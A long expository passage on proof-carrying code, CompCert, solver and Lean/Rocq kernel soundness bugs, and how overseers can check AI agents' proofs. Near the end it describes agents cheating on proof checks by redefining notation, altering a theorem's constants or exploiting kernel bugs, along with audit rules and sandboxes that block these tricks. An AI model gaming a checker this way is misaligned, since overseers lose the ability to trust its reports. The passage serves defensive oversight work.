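The producer has to derive the top row from the precondition that r0 and r0 + 8 are readable, and that r0 + 8 is writable if the word at r0 is not 0. The only missing step is to show that r0 + 8 − 8 equals r0. This is obvious for ordinary numbers, but registers wrap around to 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so the proof also needs the fact that r0 holds a valid register value.

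If someone deleted step 5 to get around the tag, the formula would require r0 + 8 to be writable in every case. The precondition doesn't imply this, so the old proof would fail and no new one could replace it. Someone can still change the code without being caught, but only if the changed code is also safe.

Necula and Lee tested the method on four packet filters, small programs that decide which network packets an application receives. Finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds, and at first a person sometimes had to add an axiom about arithmetic. Checking a proof took 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds, with a checker about five pages long. The filters ran about ten times as fast as equivalent filters in the standard system, which interpreted each filter and checked its memory accesses every time it ran. For one filter, the time saved equaled the checking time after 1,200 packets, or a little over a second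 of traffic on the network they measured.

These filters were easy cases, with at most 47 instructions and no loops. A safety proof for a loop needs an invariant, and Necula acknowledged that finding invariants is very difficult in general. But the producer can change the code to make the proof easier, for example by adding a test that an array index is in range before using it.

Like the travel contract's clauses, the policy doesn't require the code to be useful, so a packet filter that rejected every packet would pass.

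### Shrinking the trusted base

The five-page checker was only a small part of what the consumer had to trust. Appel (2001), in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, noted that the verification-condition generator in one later implementation had 23,000 lines of C. If the generator had a bug, the producer could prove the wrong formula and the checker would correctly accept the proof. The consumer also had to trust rules about data types that people had proved sound only on paper, and sometimes only in simplified form.

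Appel's foundational version has no generator. It describes the processor directly in a general-purpose logic, where *s* → *s*′ means that one permitted instruction leads from state *s* to state *s*′. If the next instruction would break the policy, the state has no successor. A state *s* is then safe if

for every *s*′ with *s* →\* *s*′, there is an *s*″ with *s*′ → *s*″,

where →\* stands for any number of steps. In other words, the program never reaches a point where its next instruction is forbidden. The producer proves this about the machine code itself and has to prove any rules about data types as well. An instruction that the description leaves out counts as forbidden, so the omission may block safe code but can't let unsafe code through.

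*A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) describes such a system, built for the Sparc processor. Its trusted base had 2,668 lines, compared with 36,000 for an earlier proof-carrying system for Java.

| Part of the trusted base | Lines |
|---|---|
| Description of the processor's instructions | 1,465 |
| Logic and arithmetic | 295 |
| Definition of safety | 105 |
| Code that reads these descriptions | 428 |
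| Code that checks proofs | 167 |
| Rest of the checker | 208 |

The code that checks proofs is tiny, and more than half of the trusted base describes the processor. This description is the system's world model, and a mistake in it could make a valid proof worthless. Appel and colleagues added 428 lines to the checker to read the description, so that a reviewer could inspect 1,865 lines of logic instead of a list of 22,270 entries.

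Appel and colleagues acknowledge that counting lines is a crude way to measure trust. But the count shows where a reviewer would spend time, and shrinking the proof-checking code further would save very little of that time.

### Checking each translation

A programmer wants compiled code to be safe and to compute the same results as the source code. In 1998, Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed translation validation. After each run of the compiler, a program called a validator compares the source with the compiled code and accepts the result only if it can show that the two behave the same way. In 2000, Necula applied the idea to GCC, a widely used C compiler, by comparing the program before and after each stage of optimisation.

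A validator can turn an unreliable compiler into a reliable one. Suppose the validator accepts a compiled program only if it behaves like the source program. Then one can run any compiler, keep its output if the validator accepts it, and report an error otherwise. This combination never delivers a wrong translation, even if the compiler produces many. But the validator may reject a correct translation because it can't verify an unusual optimisation, so validators work best when their designers know which optimisations to expect.

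The validator is part of the trusted base unless someone proves it correct. In 2008, Tristan and Leroy proved the correctness of validators that check instruction scheduling, an optimisation that reorders instructions so that the processor waits less.

The alternative is to prove the whole compiler correct once, for every program. Gernot Heiser, the lead designer of the verified operating system kernel seL4, preferred to validate GCC's output rather than use a verified compiler. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) quotes him as explaining that the compiler's proof and the seL4 proof use different logics and may also interpret C differently. In that case, even two valid proofs might not combine into a guarantee about the final machine code.

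### CompCert and its theorem

CompCert, the verified compiler that Heiser decided against, is mainly the work of Xavier Leroy and his collaborators. They wrote most of it in the proof assistant Coq and proved that it preserves the meaning of programs. Its developers intend it for software on which lives depend, and it accepts almost all of C.

The meaning of a program here is its observable behaviour, such as its input and output and whether it ever stops. Let Beh(*P*) be the set of behaviours that program *P* may have. The main theorem, called semantic preservation, is roughly that if CompCert compiles *S* to *C* without reporting an error, and *S* has no undefined behaviour, then

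Beh(*C*) ⊆ Beh(*S*).

The compiled program can therefore do only what the source program was allowed to do, as Greenman also explains in *CompCert Overview* (2015). It may not be able to do everything the source program was allowed to do, because C leaves some choices to the compiler. Suppose a program adds the results of two functions, one of which prints "a" and the other "b". C allows the functions to run in either order, so the source program may print "ab" or "ba", but the compiled program may always print "ab".

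CompCert's theorem guarantees nothing about a program with undefined behaviour. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds, including reading past the end of an array, and gives no meaning to a program that does any of them. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the compiler will succeed, or that the source program does what its author wanted.

### An untrusted register allocator

CompCert's register allocator closely resembles an agent's solver. It decides which variable goes in which register at each point in a program. This is a difficult search problem because a processor has only a few registers, but a program may have hundreds of variables. CompCert therefore uses a fast program that nobody has proved correct to find a good arrangement, and a verified validator to check the result. Rideau and Leroy published a validator of this kind in 2010, with a Coq proof that it is sound.

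Suppose a function calculates the cost of two nights in a hotel plus a single booking fee. The price of one night starts in register R1 and the fee in R2. An allocator could propose either of these translations:

| Source | Correct translation | Faulty translation |
|---|---|---|
| sum = price + fee | R2 = R1 + R2 | R1 = R1 + R2 |
| total = sum + price | R2 = R2 + R1 | R1 = R1 + R1 |
| return total | return R2 | return R1 |

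With a price of 100 euros and a fee of 20, the correct translation returns 220. The faulty one returns 240 because it overwrites the price with the sum and then counts the fee twice. A test with a fee of 0 would not reveal the mistake, since both versions would return 200.

The validator doesn't need to try any prices. It works backward and records which variable each register has to contain. For the correct translation, it reasons as follows:

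1. At the end, R2 must contain the total.
2. The middle line calculates the total from R2 and R1, so before it R2 must contain the sum and R1 the price.
3. The top line puts the sum in R2 and leaves R1 unchanged, so before it R1 must contain the price and R2 the fee.

This is how the function starts, so the validator accepts the translation. In the faulty translation, R1 would have to contain both the sum and the price before the middle line. The top line has replaced the price with the sum, so the validator rejects the translation and compilation stops. In code with loops, the validator has to repeat this process until its list of requirements stops changing.

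A better allocator can make programs faster without weakening the guarantee. Its designers could replace it with an AI model, and the validator's proof would still apply. They would have to be careful, however, because Coq treats a function as a mathematical object that always returns the same output for the same input. Monniaux and Boulmé show that this assumption can fail for a function that counts its own calls. Coq can prove that two calls return equal values, but the values differ when the program runs.

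They consider it unlikely that CompCert's allocator could cause such an error, though they can't rule it out. The risk would be more serious with an AI model, which often gives different answers to the same question. One solution is a proof method that allows the answers to differ, which CompCert-KVX, an extended version of CompCert, uses for some components. Another is to store the first answer and reuse it, as the travel contract does with hotel ratings.

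### Testing compilers with random programs

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert and ten other compilers using Csmith, a program they wrote to generate random C programs. They compiled each generated program with several compilers. Every program prints a number calculated from its variables, so if the compiled versions print different numbers, at least one compiler has made a mistake. The compiler that disagrees with the majority is probably at fault.

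The vote works only if the source program has a single correct result, so Csmith had to avoid all 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of behaviour for which C lets the compiler choose. It analyses each piece of code during generation and discards any that might behave in one of these ways. The vote could also fail if most compilers made the same mistake, but Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result.

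Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, another widely used compiler system. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

CompCert's wrong-code bugs were in parts that the proof did not cover. One involved the comparison −1 ≤ (1 && *x*). The right side is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true and the program should return 1. It returned 0 because CompCert's unverified front end, which reads the source code and prepares it for the verified stages, handled the types incorrectly. Yang and colleagues found five similar bugs in the front end, and the main developer responded by extending the proof to cover more of it.

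Two other bugs arose because the description of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert produced instructions with numbers that were too large. These instructions did no harm only because the assembler, which turns instructions into binary code, rejected them.

After the developers fixed CompCert's front end, Yang and colleagues tested the newest version for about six years of processor time and found no more cases where it produced wrong code. Every other compiler they tested had bugs in its middle stages, where most optimisation takes place, but they found none in CompCert's.

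CompCert is easier to get right because it optimises less. According to its manual, the code it produces runs about 90% as fast as code from GCC 11 at GCC's lowest optimisation level, measured on 64-bit ARM processors. But Csmith found 4 bugs in GCC and 19 in LLVM that appeared even with optimisation switched off, so the difference in optimisation can't fully explain CompCert's better result. Csmith also left out several features of C, including decimal arithmetic and recursion. The test is therefore strong evidence that the verified stages work correctly on the kinds of program it generated, but weaker evidence for programs that use the missing features.

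### What users of CompCert still have to trust

Monniaux and Boulmé examined CompCert's trusted base in detail, along with two extended versions. Users have to trust Coq's kernel, the software that turns Coq code into a running program, the formal descriptions of C and of the processor, and several unverified stages at the beginning and end of compilation. They also have to trust the assembler and the linker, which combines separately compiled pieces. The errors and doubtful assumptions that Monniaux and Boulmé discuss include these:

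| Trusted part | Problem |
|---|---|
| Printing instructions | CompCert-KVX printed the instruction "nand" as "and", which computes the opposite result. |
| Expanding complex operations | On four families of processors, copying a block of memory could produce wrong code because of a faulty test for overlapping registers. |
| Describing the processor | CompCert-KVX assumed that certain invalid reads from memory always return 0, but the real processor may return something else. |
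| Listing side effects | The descriptions of some operations left out registers that those operations overwrite. |
| Describing memory | CompCert assumes that a request for more memory always succeeds, but a real computer can run out. |

The missing side effects apparently caused no wrong code, because CompCert happened to keep nothing important in the affected registers. But a developer could have added an optimisation that used those registers, proved it correct, and still had a compiler that produced wrong code. An omission in an agent's world model could similarly stay harmless until somebody gives the agent a new tool.

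Monniaux and Boulmé found no errors in the verified parts of CompCert. Most of the bugs were in the last stage, which expands and prints instructions. They attribute these bugs mainly to ordinary problems, such as the tedium of writing hundreds of similar cases and the difficulty of keeping two files consistent. They recommend systematic testing, above all of the formal description of the processor against the real one. Academic researchers had paid more attention to eliminating the need to trust the software that translates Coq code, although no known bug in that software had made CompCert produce wrong code.

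They also describe CompCert's bug count as many orders of magnitude lower than that of ordinary compilers. For comparison, Sun, Zhang and Su (2016) examined about 50,000 bugs in *Toward understanding compiler bugs in GCC and LLVM*. Comparing these counts exaggerates the effect of verification, because GCC and LLVM have far more users, languages and features. The location of the bugs is better evidence, because it lets us compare verified and unverified parts of the same compiler.

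### Verified systems on a network

Many agents depend on networks, remote services and other programs, while a compiler reads a file and writes another one. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined software closer to the agents' situation. They studied IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that keep copies of data on several computers. They read the code, tested the systems with damaged or repeated network messages and simulated crashes, and looked for bugs known from similar unverified systems.

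They found 16 bugs. None were in the verified protocols (the rules by which the computers coordinate), although the team looked for protocol bugs for more than eight months. They were in three other places:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. |
| Verification tools | 3 | An interruption at the wrong moment could make IronFleet's tools accept an incorrect program. |
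| Connection to the operating system and network | 11 | Chapar applied an update again when the network delivered the same message twice. |

The Chapar bug came from combining two reasonable designs, a verified algorithm that assumed a reliable network and surrounding code whose messages could be lost or repeated. An old update could therefore overwrite a newer one. An agent faces the same danger if its world model assumes that each payment request arrives once. If the connection fails and the software resends the request, the customer may pay twice.

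Verdi had a bug that resembles prompt injection. Its clients could store a value under any name, and the server wrote requests as lines of text. Fonseca and colleagues chose a name that contained a line break followed by text in the format of another request. The server treated the second line as a separate request, and later requests returned the wrong values. The proof about the protocol was still valid, but it applied to the requests the protocol received, which differed from those the client had sent.

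The faulty connecting code was only a few hundred lines long, a tiny part of the trusted base. This makes testing practical, because testers can focus on the places where verified and unverified code meet. Fonseca and colleagues built tests that detect 13 of the 16 bugs. All three systems were research prototypes, so the number of bugs may not be typical of finished products. But errors were also concentrated at the edges of CompCert, a mature compiler, so the pattern probably isn't just due to unfinished software.

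### From compilers to agents

The division of labour between CompCert's allocator and its validator applies directly to agents, as does the rule that the consumer of proof-carrying code computes the formula itself. The bugs in CompCert and the distributed systems suggest that an overseer who has adopted both should spend most of the remaining effort testing the tools, their descriptions and the code that connects them to the checker.

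Checking an agent's proofs may demand more of the checker than verifying a compiler did. Monniaux and Boulmé aren't very worried about CompCert, even though they report that developers find about one critical bug a year in Coq, because CompCert's designers don't want to prove false theorems and are unlikely to trigger such a bug by accident without anyone noticing. An agent that gains something from an accepted proof might look for these bugs on purpose. CompCert's good record therefore doesn't show how well a checker would withstand a capable agent trying to get a false proof accepted.

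A late rejection is also more serious with an agent than with a compiler, which can discard a faulty translation. An agent may be unable to take back an email or a payment.

The largest difference between compilers and AI agents is in the specification. A compiler receives a source program, which defines exactly what the compiled program should do. The source and target languages both have written definitions of what each instruction means, and a single proof about the compiler covers every program it compiles. When an agent is told to "arrange a nice holiday", there is no source program to compare its plan with and no formal definition of "nice". Descriptions of the agent's tools can be reused across tasks, but each new task may need a new specification.

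Some of an agent's tasks come much closer to compilation. Refactoring means reorganising a program without changing what it does, so the old program can serve as the specification for the new one. For every input *x*, the requirement is

new(*x*) = old(*x*).

A validator could check this much as it checks a compiler's output, if the language has a formal semantics. The agent would also have to preserve the old program's bugs, unless a person listed the ones it should fix. If the program should also run faster, somebody has to add a speed requirement, because the equation covers only results.

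Moving data from one database to another is similar. Let *f* convert an old record *r* to the new format, and let *g* convert it back. If the agent must not lose any information, then every record has to satisfy

*g*(*f*(*r*)) = *r*.

Suppose the old database stores first names and surnames separately, and the agent joins them with a space. "Ana María" and "López" become "Ana María López", but so do "Ana" and "María López". No function *g* can recover both originals, so the agent can't prove the requirement and has to keep the names separate or record where the surname begins. The agent could still satisfy the equation if it put a customer's name in the address field, as long as *g* moved it back. A person therefore has to specify what each new field means, which is a much smaller job than defining a nice holiday.

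## Errors found in solvers and proof checkers

A sound checker can catch a solver's mistake, but the overseer may never find out about a mistake in the checker itself. Testers have found hundreds of wrong answers from widely used solvers. Soundness bugs in proof checkers seemed much rarer until 2026, when people began using AI models to search for them.

### Wrong answers from solvers

Most known solver bugs were found by fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of generated inputs, as Csmith did with compilers. In 2010, Brummayer, Lonsing and Biere fuzzed SAT solvers and found crashes, wrong verdicts, and reported solutions that did not satisfy the formula.

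SMT solvers accept a much richer language, so it is harder to generate useful formulas whose correct answers the tester already knows. Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020), in *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion*, did it by combining two formulas with known answers. Take *x* > 3 and *y* < 2, which are both satisfiable. If a new variable *z* stands for *x* + *y*, then *x* is the same as *z* − *y*, and *y* is the same as *z* − *x*. The combined formula is

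*z* − *y* > 3 and *z* − *x* < 2.

Any values of *x* and *y* that satisfy the two originals also satisfy this formula when *z* = *x* + *y*, so a solver that returns "unsatisfiable" must be wrong, however complicated the originals were. In four months the method found 45 bugs in Z3 and CVC4, two leading SMT solvers. Twenty-nine were soundness bugs, in which a solver returns "unsatisfiable" for a satisfiable formula or "satisfiable" for an unsatisfiable one.

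The same three researchers then tried the simpler method of replacing an operator in an existing formula with a similar one, such as < for ≤, and comparing the two solvers' answers. After a year, the developers had confirmed 819 bugs found this way, including 184 soundness bugs. Of the soundness bugs, 27 were in CVC4, which had a reputation for being very stable.

These counts don't measure how often solvers are wrong in ordinary use, because the formulas were often strange and 330 of the 819 bugs were outside the solvers' default modes. But an agent that can influence the formula may produce similar ones, by accident or on purpose. Wrong "unsatisfiable" answers are more dangerous than wrong "satisfiable" ones, because substituting the solver's values into the formula exposes only the latter.

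### The proof rule in SAT competitions

SAT solvers compete regularly on a common set of formulas. In 2013 the organisers introduced a track in which an "unsatisfiable" answer counted only with a proof, and they later extended the rule to the main track. In several recent years, solvers have had 5,000 seconds to find an answer and the checker has had 40,000 seconds to confirm it. A solver gains nothing from a fast but wrong "unsatisfiable" answer, since no valid proof of it exists.

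Checking proofs also catches errors that comparing solvers' answers can't. A solver may take an invalid step and still reach the right verdict by luck. Its answer then matches every other solver's, but its proof fails because the checker examines each step. Solver developers therefore run a proof checker while they fuzz.

The usual program for checking DRAT proofs, DRAT-trim, is fast C code that nobody has proved correct. As with LRAT's first checkers, the remedy is to use such a program only to add hints and let a verified program decide whether the proof is valid. Tan, Heule and Myreen (2021) took this further with cake_lpr, proving in the proof assistant HOL4 that if cake_lpr reports a formula as verified, the formula in the input file is unsatisfiable. The theorem applies to the checker's machine code because they compiled it with CakeML, a verified compiler. The theorem also covers the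 code that reads the formula, which the proofs about planning validators did not. Users still have to trust HOL4, the formal descriptions of the processor and of the operating system's file functions, and the computer itself.

### Solver features that lack certificates

DRAT can in principle express all the common techniques of SAT solvers, but some of the proofs are impractically long, including some that use symmetry. A single RAT step can deal with two identical drives. If dozens of files and drives are interchangeable, the solver may try to rule out a great many rearrangements at once, and justifying this in DRAT can take longer than the search it saves. Solvers built for the main track had little reason to include such techniques. Bogaerts, Gocht, McCreesh and Nordström gave VeriPB a rule for symmetry in 2022, and the competition accepted VeriPB proofs in 2023.

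Parallel solvers, which share learned clauses among many processors, had no practical way to combine their work into one proof until researchers published a method in 2023. The SMT solver competition has not required entrants to produce proofs. SMT proofs may also contain holes, where the solver asserts that a simplification is correct without justifying it. Proof support for floating-point arithmetic has developed more slowly than for whole-number arithmetic. Commercial optimisation programs usually provide no certificate, and they calculate with rounded decimals, so a claim that no better plan exists may be slightly wrong even without a bug.

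An overseer who requires certificates has to switch off the solver features that can't produce them. The solver then runs slower and leaves more problems unsolved.

### Soundness bugs in Rocq and Lean

The kernel of a proof assistant has to do more than an LRAT checker, because it must handle definitions, recursive functions and complicated data types as well as the steps of a proof. A soundness bug in the kernel is also likely to make every statement provable, because a single contradiction implies all of them. If an agent could prove one contradiction to the Airlock's checker, it could "prove" that any booking was within the budget.

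Leonardo de Moura, who created both Lean and Z3, reported in March 2026 that people had used Anthropic's model Claude to help find seven soundness bugs in Rocq. Monniaux and Boulmé had earlier reported about one critical bug a year in Rocq, then called Coq. The new models probably made it easier to find bugs that had been in the code for some time.

Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug in Lean's kernel with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers released a fix on 22 July. According to the release notes in the Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), exploiting the bug required hostile code running in the same process as the kernel, and such code already had cruder ways of getting a bad proof accepted. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool recommended for checking untrusted proofs.

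The next bug, in Lean's kernel, was worse, and this time it affected comparator too. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an invalid "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, that relied on the bug. The conjecture states that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if one repeatedly halves it when it is even and triples it and adds 1 when it is odd. Both the kernel and nanoda, an independent checker written in a different programming language, accepted the disproof.

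The two programs accepted the false proof because of unrelated bugs. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the copy of nanoda was a week old and had a bug that its developer had already fixed. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but couldn't rule out that the model had seen the public report about nanoda. An overseer should allow for that possibility, because an agent with internet access can read bug reports, and the overseer may not have installed the fix.

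### The response

Kiran Gopinathan reduced the false disproof to a small example and reported it on 28 July. The developers wrote a fix within an hour, and a corrected version of Lean came out the same day. The release notes, *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), told anyone dealing with malicious proofs to update nanoda as well. The service that runs comparator online now uses nanoda by default, and the developers follow nanoda's updates daily.

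Fixing a kernel bug quickly protects only future checks. A bug found in July may have affected a proof that an overseer accepted in June. Anyone who kept the proof can recheck it with the corrected kernel.

Lean's front end, which translates what people write into the detailed form that the kernel reads, would have caught the error. The bug could be reached only by bypassing the front end, so some people suggested restricting the features that allow this. De Moura disagreed because an attacker could bypass it in other ways, such as by writing compiled Lean files directly. In his view, the kernel has to reject bad input on its own. Proof-carrying code and the Airlock follow the same principle by treating everything the producer or the agent sends as untrusted.

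Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped the developers look for more bugs using an AI model specialised in cybersecurity, which found further mistakes in the kernel. The developers fixed these with six changes to the code and added the false proof to the tests that new checkers have to pass.

In October, Lean's developers made rechecking much easier. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a new command that exports a finished project to a file and has a stripped-down version of the official kernel check it inside a sandbox. The exported file contains only the statements and proofs, whereas a Lean source file can run programs while Lean reads it. Someone who compiles an agent's proof without a sandbox may therefore be running the agent's code, which could in principle destroy the archive that the proof was meant to show was safe.

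A stricter setting of the command runs four additional kernels. It also runs a version of the official kernel that stops if something corrupts its memory, whereas the ordinary version might continue and return a wrong verdict.

### Kernels with proofs of their own

One of the additional kernels is con-leche, the first Lean kernel written in Lean that comes with a proof of its consistency. Claude wrote the program and the proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean.

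In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recounts that he first tried having Claude modify nanoda to justify each of its steps in a simpler logical system based on sets. Each accepted proof would then have had its own justification, much as translation validation checks each run of a compiler. The modified checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use. Con-leche instead has a single proof that covers every run, as CompCert does.

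The proof interprets Lean in set theory. In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of it is a term of that type. Write [*t*] for the set that represents a type *t*, and [*e*] for the object that represents a term *e*. If con-leche accepts *e* as a proof of *t*, then

[*e*] ∈ [*t*].

The statement "False" corresponds to the empty set. Since the empty set has no members, con-leche can't accept a proof of "False", and therefore can't accept a contradiction. This rules out kernel programming mistakes like those found in July. It also answers the worry that Lean's logic might be inconsistent, provided the set theory is consistent.

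De Moura reports no loss of speed. On Mathlib, con-leche executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel, and it checks the whole library in about 100 seconds using eight threads.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions, the first of which is that the set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that a consistent system strong enough for ordinary mathematics can't prove its own consistency. Mathematicians have used set theory for a century, so this is probably the safest part of the argument.

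The official Lean kernel also checked the proof that con-leche is consistent. This is slightly circular, since distrust of that kernel was the reason for writing con-leche. A bug in the official kernel could have made it accept an invalid proof, but the bug would have had to affect this particular proof, and anyone who doubts the result can try checking it with another kernel.

That leaves the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program and the runtime, the supporting code it uses as it runs. Errors in either are a realistic concern. In September the security company Trail of Bits reported a basic function in Lean whose compiled version gave a different result from its logical definition (*A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). This mismatch was enough to derive a contradiction, although the kernel had no bug. In *who watches the watchers*, kirancodes describes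 AI-driven fuzzing that found bugs in lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. The bugs were in places the proofs didn't cover.

Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, producing a second kernel called con-ron. With Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, he proved that con-ron follows con-leche's checking algorithm. The two kernels use different compilers and runtimes. An error in Lean's compiler could make con-leche accept an invalid proof, but the Rust compiler is very unlikely to have the same error. Using both kernels gives little extra protection against a mistake in the definitions on which both proofs depend, because the mistake would affect both kernels.

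### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

Soon after the new kernels appeared, there was an important proof for them to check. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis states that all the "nontrivial" zeros of a function closely connected to the prime numbers have real part 1/2. Nobody could have read the proof in a day, but the kernels could check whether it was valid without anyone reading it.

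Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of the checks. The exported proof took up 61.6 gigabytes. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded these results by the end of the first day:

| Checker | Result |
|---|---|
| con-leche, newest version | Accepted the proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| nanoda | Accepted it in 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 threads |
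| lean4lean | Accepted all 175,187 modules, five of them after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps |
| con-leche and con-ron, versions shipped with Lean | Declined, because they did not support one data type that the proof uses |

The versions in the last row reported that they couldn't handle the proof, not that they had found an error in it. The action has to wait in either case, but an overseer's software needs to distinguish such a report from a rejection, because the report gives information about the checker rather than the proof.

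A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) announced that the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several checkers by other developers had accepted the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code themselves and obtained the same exported file. Two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as defined in Mathlib, a definition experts had examined long before.

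This is about as trustworthy as an accepted certificate can be. The proof was far too long to read, but the statement takes up two lines, and the definitions behind it were public and familiar. An agent's certificate about a holiday could pass the same kernels and still deserve much less trust, because nobody has spent years examining its definitions, such as what counts as an acceptable hotel.

### Are independent checkers worth the cost?

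An independent checker can only check a proof that has been stored in full. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026), one of the creators of Isabelle, argues that storing full proofs is wasteful. Isabelle follows a 1970s design called LCF, in which "theorem" is a protected data type. Only the kernel's functions can create a value of that type, and each function carries out one rule of logic. The kernel must therefore have carried out every step leading to a theorem, so the system can discard those steps to save memory.

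Paulson compares stored proofs to a spare car that one tows everywhere in case the first breaks down. Two days after the July fix, he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a kernel had missed. When Lean's kernel failed, the independent checker nanoda had failed as well.

Paulson also thinks that systems that store proofs tend to put too much into the kernel. Lean's kernel directly handles the complicated data types involved in the July bug. Isabelle constructs such types from a few simple axioms, using proofs that the kernel checks like any others. The construction is laborious, but a mistake in it can't lead to a contradiction. Paulson concedes that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. For people who care most about soundness, he recommends the smaller systems HOL Light and HOL4, or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light.

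De Moura draws the opposite conclusion from the July bug. A false proof can get past one kernel by exploiting a single bug, but to get past two it must exploit a bug in each. Kumar's disproof exploited bugs in both checkers only because one of them was out of date. Two days after Paulson's post, de Moura also reported that nanoda caught all the further kernel bugs that Selsam's search had found.

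That is the kind of evidence Paulson said he had never seen, but it answers only part of his objection. The errors came from a deliberate search, and there was no case in which someone used one to get a false theorem into a real project and nanoda caught it. Still, an overseer has to worry about deliberate searches, so a checker that withstands them is more useful to an overseer than to a mathematician who only makes honest mistakes.

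The number of kernels matters less than how different they are. When Mario Carneiro wrote lean4lean, he ported its treatment of these data types from the official kernel, and the July bug came with it. Checking a proof with both kernels would therefore have given no protection against that bug. Breitner counts 36 checkers in a public collection for comparing them, but nobody can say how many of those would fail together.

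Paulson's point about computing resources is clearly right for the largest proofs. Checking the exported proof of the Riemann hypothesis with con-leche takes about 50 gigabytes of memory. De Moura acknowledges that current external checking can't keep up with the biggest projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines. But an agent's proof that a booking fits a budget may be a single line, and running five kernels on it takes almost no computation.

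Oversight is another reason to store proofs. In an LCF system, the evidence for a theorem is that a particular copy of the program produced it. An overseer who received a theorem from an agent would therefore have to rerun the agent's proof script, which means running the agent's code. A stored proof is data, so the overseer can check it without running that code. Storing proofs is compatible with Paulson's advice to keep kernels small. Lean's developers are partly following that advice by simplifying the logic that the kernel has to implement, and one of them is working on smaller kernels.

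### Do agents exploit such bugs?

In all these cases, people had set out to find the bugs or had helped to produce the false proof. Breitner wrote in December 2026 that he had not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to. He had seen only publicity stunts in which people made it look as if one had.

This is one expert's experience, but Breitner works on Lean's kernels and would probably have heard of a clear case. His experience is less reassuring about the future. Agents have already used easier tricks, such as redefining notation so that a trivial proof appears to settle a hard problem. As long as such tricks work, an agent doesn't need a kernel bug to cheat. If overseers block them, a kernel bug may become the easiest way left to cheat, and models are now good at finding such bugs.

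### Rules for accepting a submitted proof

Most of the easy tricks change what the kernel checks, not the kernel itself. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may try to mislead. It puts all unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the second group. This is a sensible default and doesn't imply that any particular model is trying to mislead, since a reviewer can't tell whether an unread proof is honest or malicious.

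The manual recommends comparator for such proofs. The person who wants the proof first writes a challenge file with the exact statement and a placeholder for the proof, importing only libraries they trust. Comparator then checks that a separately submitted proof proves the same statement, that it uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. Lean's leaderboard for AI systems uses this test to decide which solutions count, and doesn't require them to be readable by humans.

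Fixing the statement beforehand in a challenge file prevents a valid proof of the wrong theorem from passing. Such a proof can be submitted without any intent to cheat. OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 290 of the results came with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that in around 38 of these the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed the kernel could easily have assumed it. A challenge file exposes the difference, but it doesn't help if the challenge itself is wrong. Getting the challenge right depends on translating the instructions correctly.

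The rule about axioms prevents an agent from assuming its conclusion, and uses the same kind of list as Koomullil's auditor. Alpöge's proof depends on three standard Lean axioms, which most of Mathlib also uses. The false proof that Trail of Bits built in September depended on a fourth axiom, that the results of compiled code can be trusted. The editor marked the theorem as proved, but anyone who accepted only the three standard axioms would have rejected the proof.

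In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) didn't rule out extra axioms, for instance to stand in for an earlier result that is too hard to formalise, but he estimated that each one makes a proof twice as hard to trust. A strict rule also has a drawback, because Szeider's method of importing huge SAT certificates into Lean relies on compiled code. An overseer who refuses to trust the compiler probably has to give up those certificates or check them more slowly.

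Another approach is to compare the file before and after the agent has worked on it. Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ProsaBuddy*, built an agent that proves timing guarantees for real-time systems in Rocq. It received 24 statements with the proofs missing and proved 17 of them. The agent works in a sandbox where it can read the trusted libraries but can't change them. When it declares a proof finished, a separate process audits the file in three steps:

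1. Rocq has to accept the file, with no unfinished parts.
2. Between the start and the end of the proof, the file may contain only commands that advance the proof or ask for information. Commands that add an axiom, define something, change notation or start another proof are forbidden.
3. The audit compares the file with a copy saved before the agent started. Outside the proof, the only permitted change is to import one of two trusted libraries at the top.

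Suppose an agent has to prove that a program responds within 10 milliseconds. It could change the 10 to 1,000 in the statement, or keep the statement and redefine "respond" to mean very little. Rocq might accept either version. The third step rejects both because the changes lie outside the proof.

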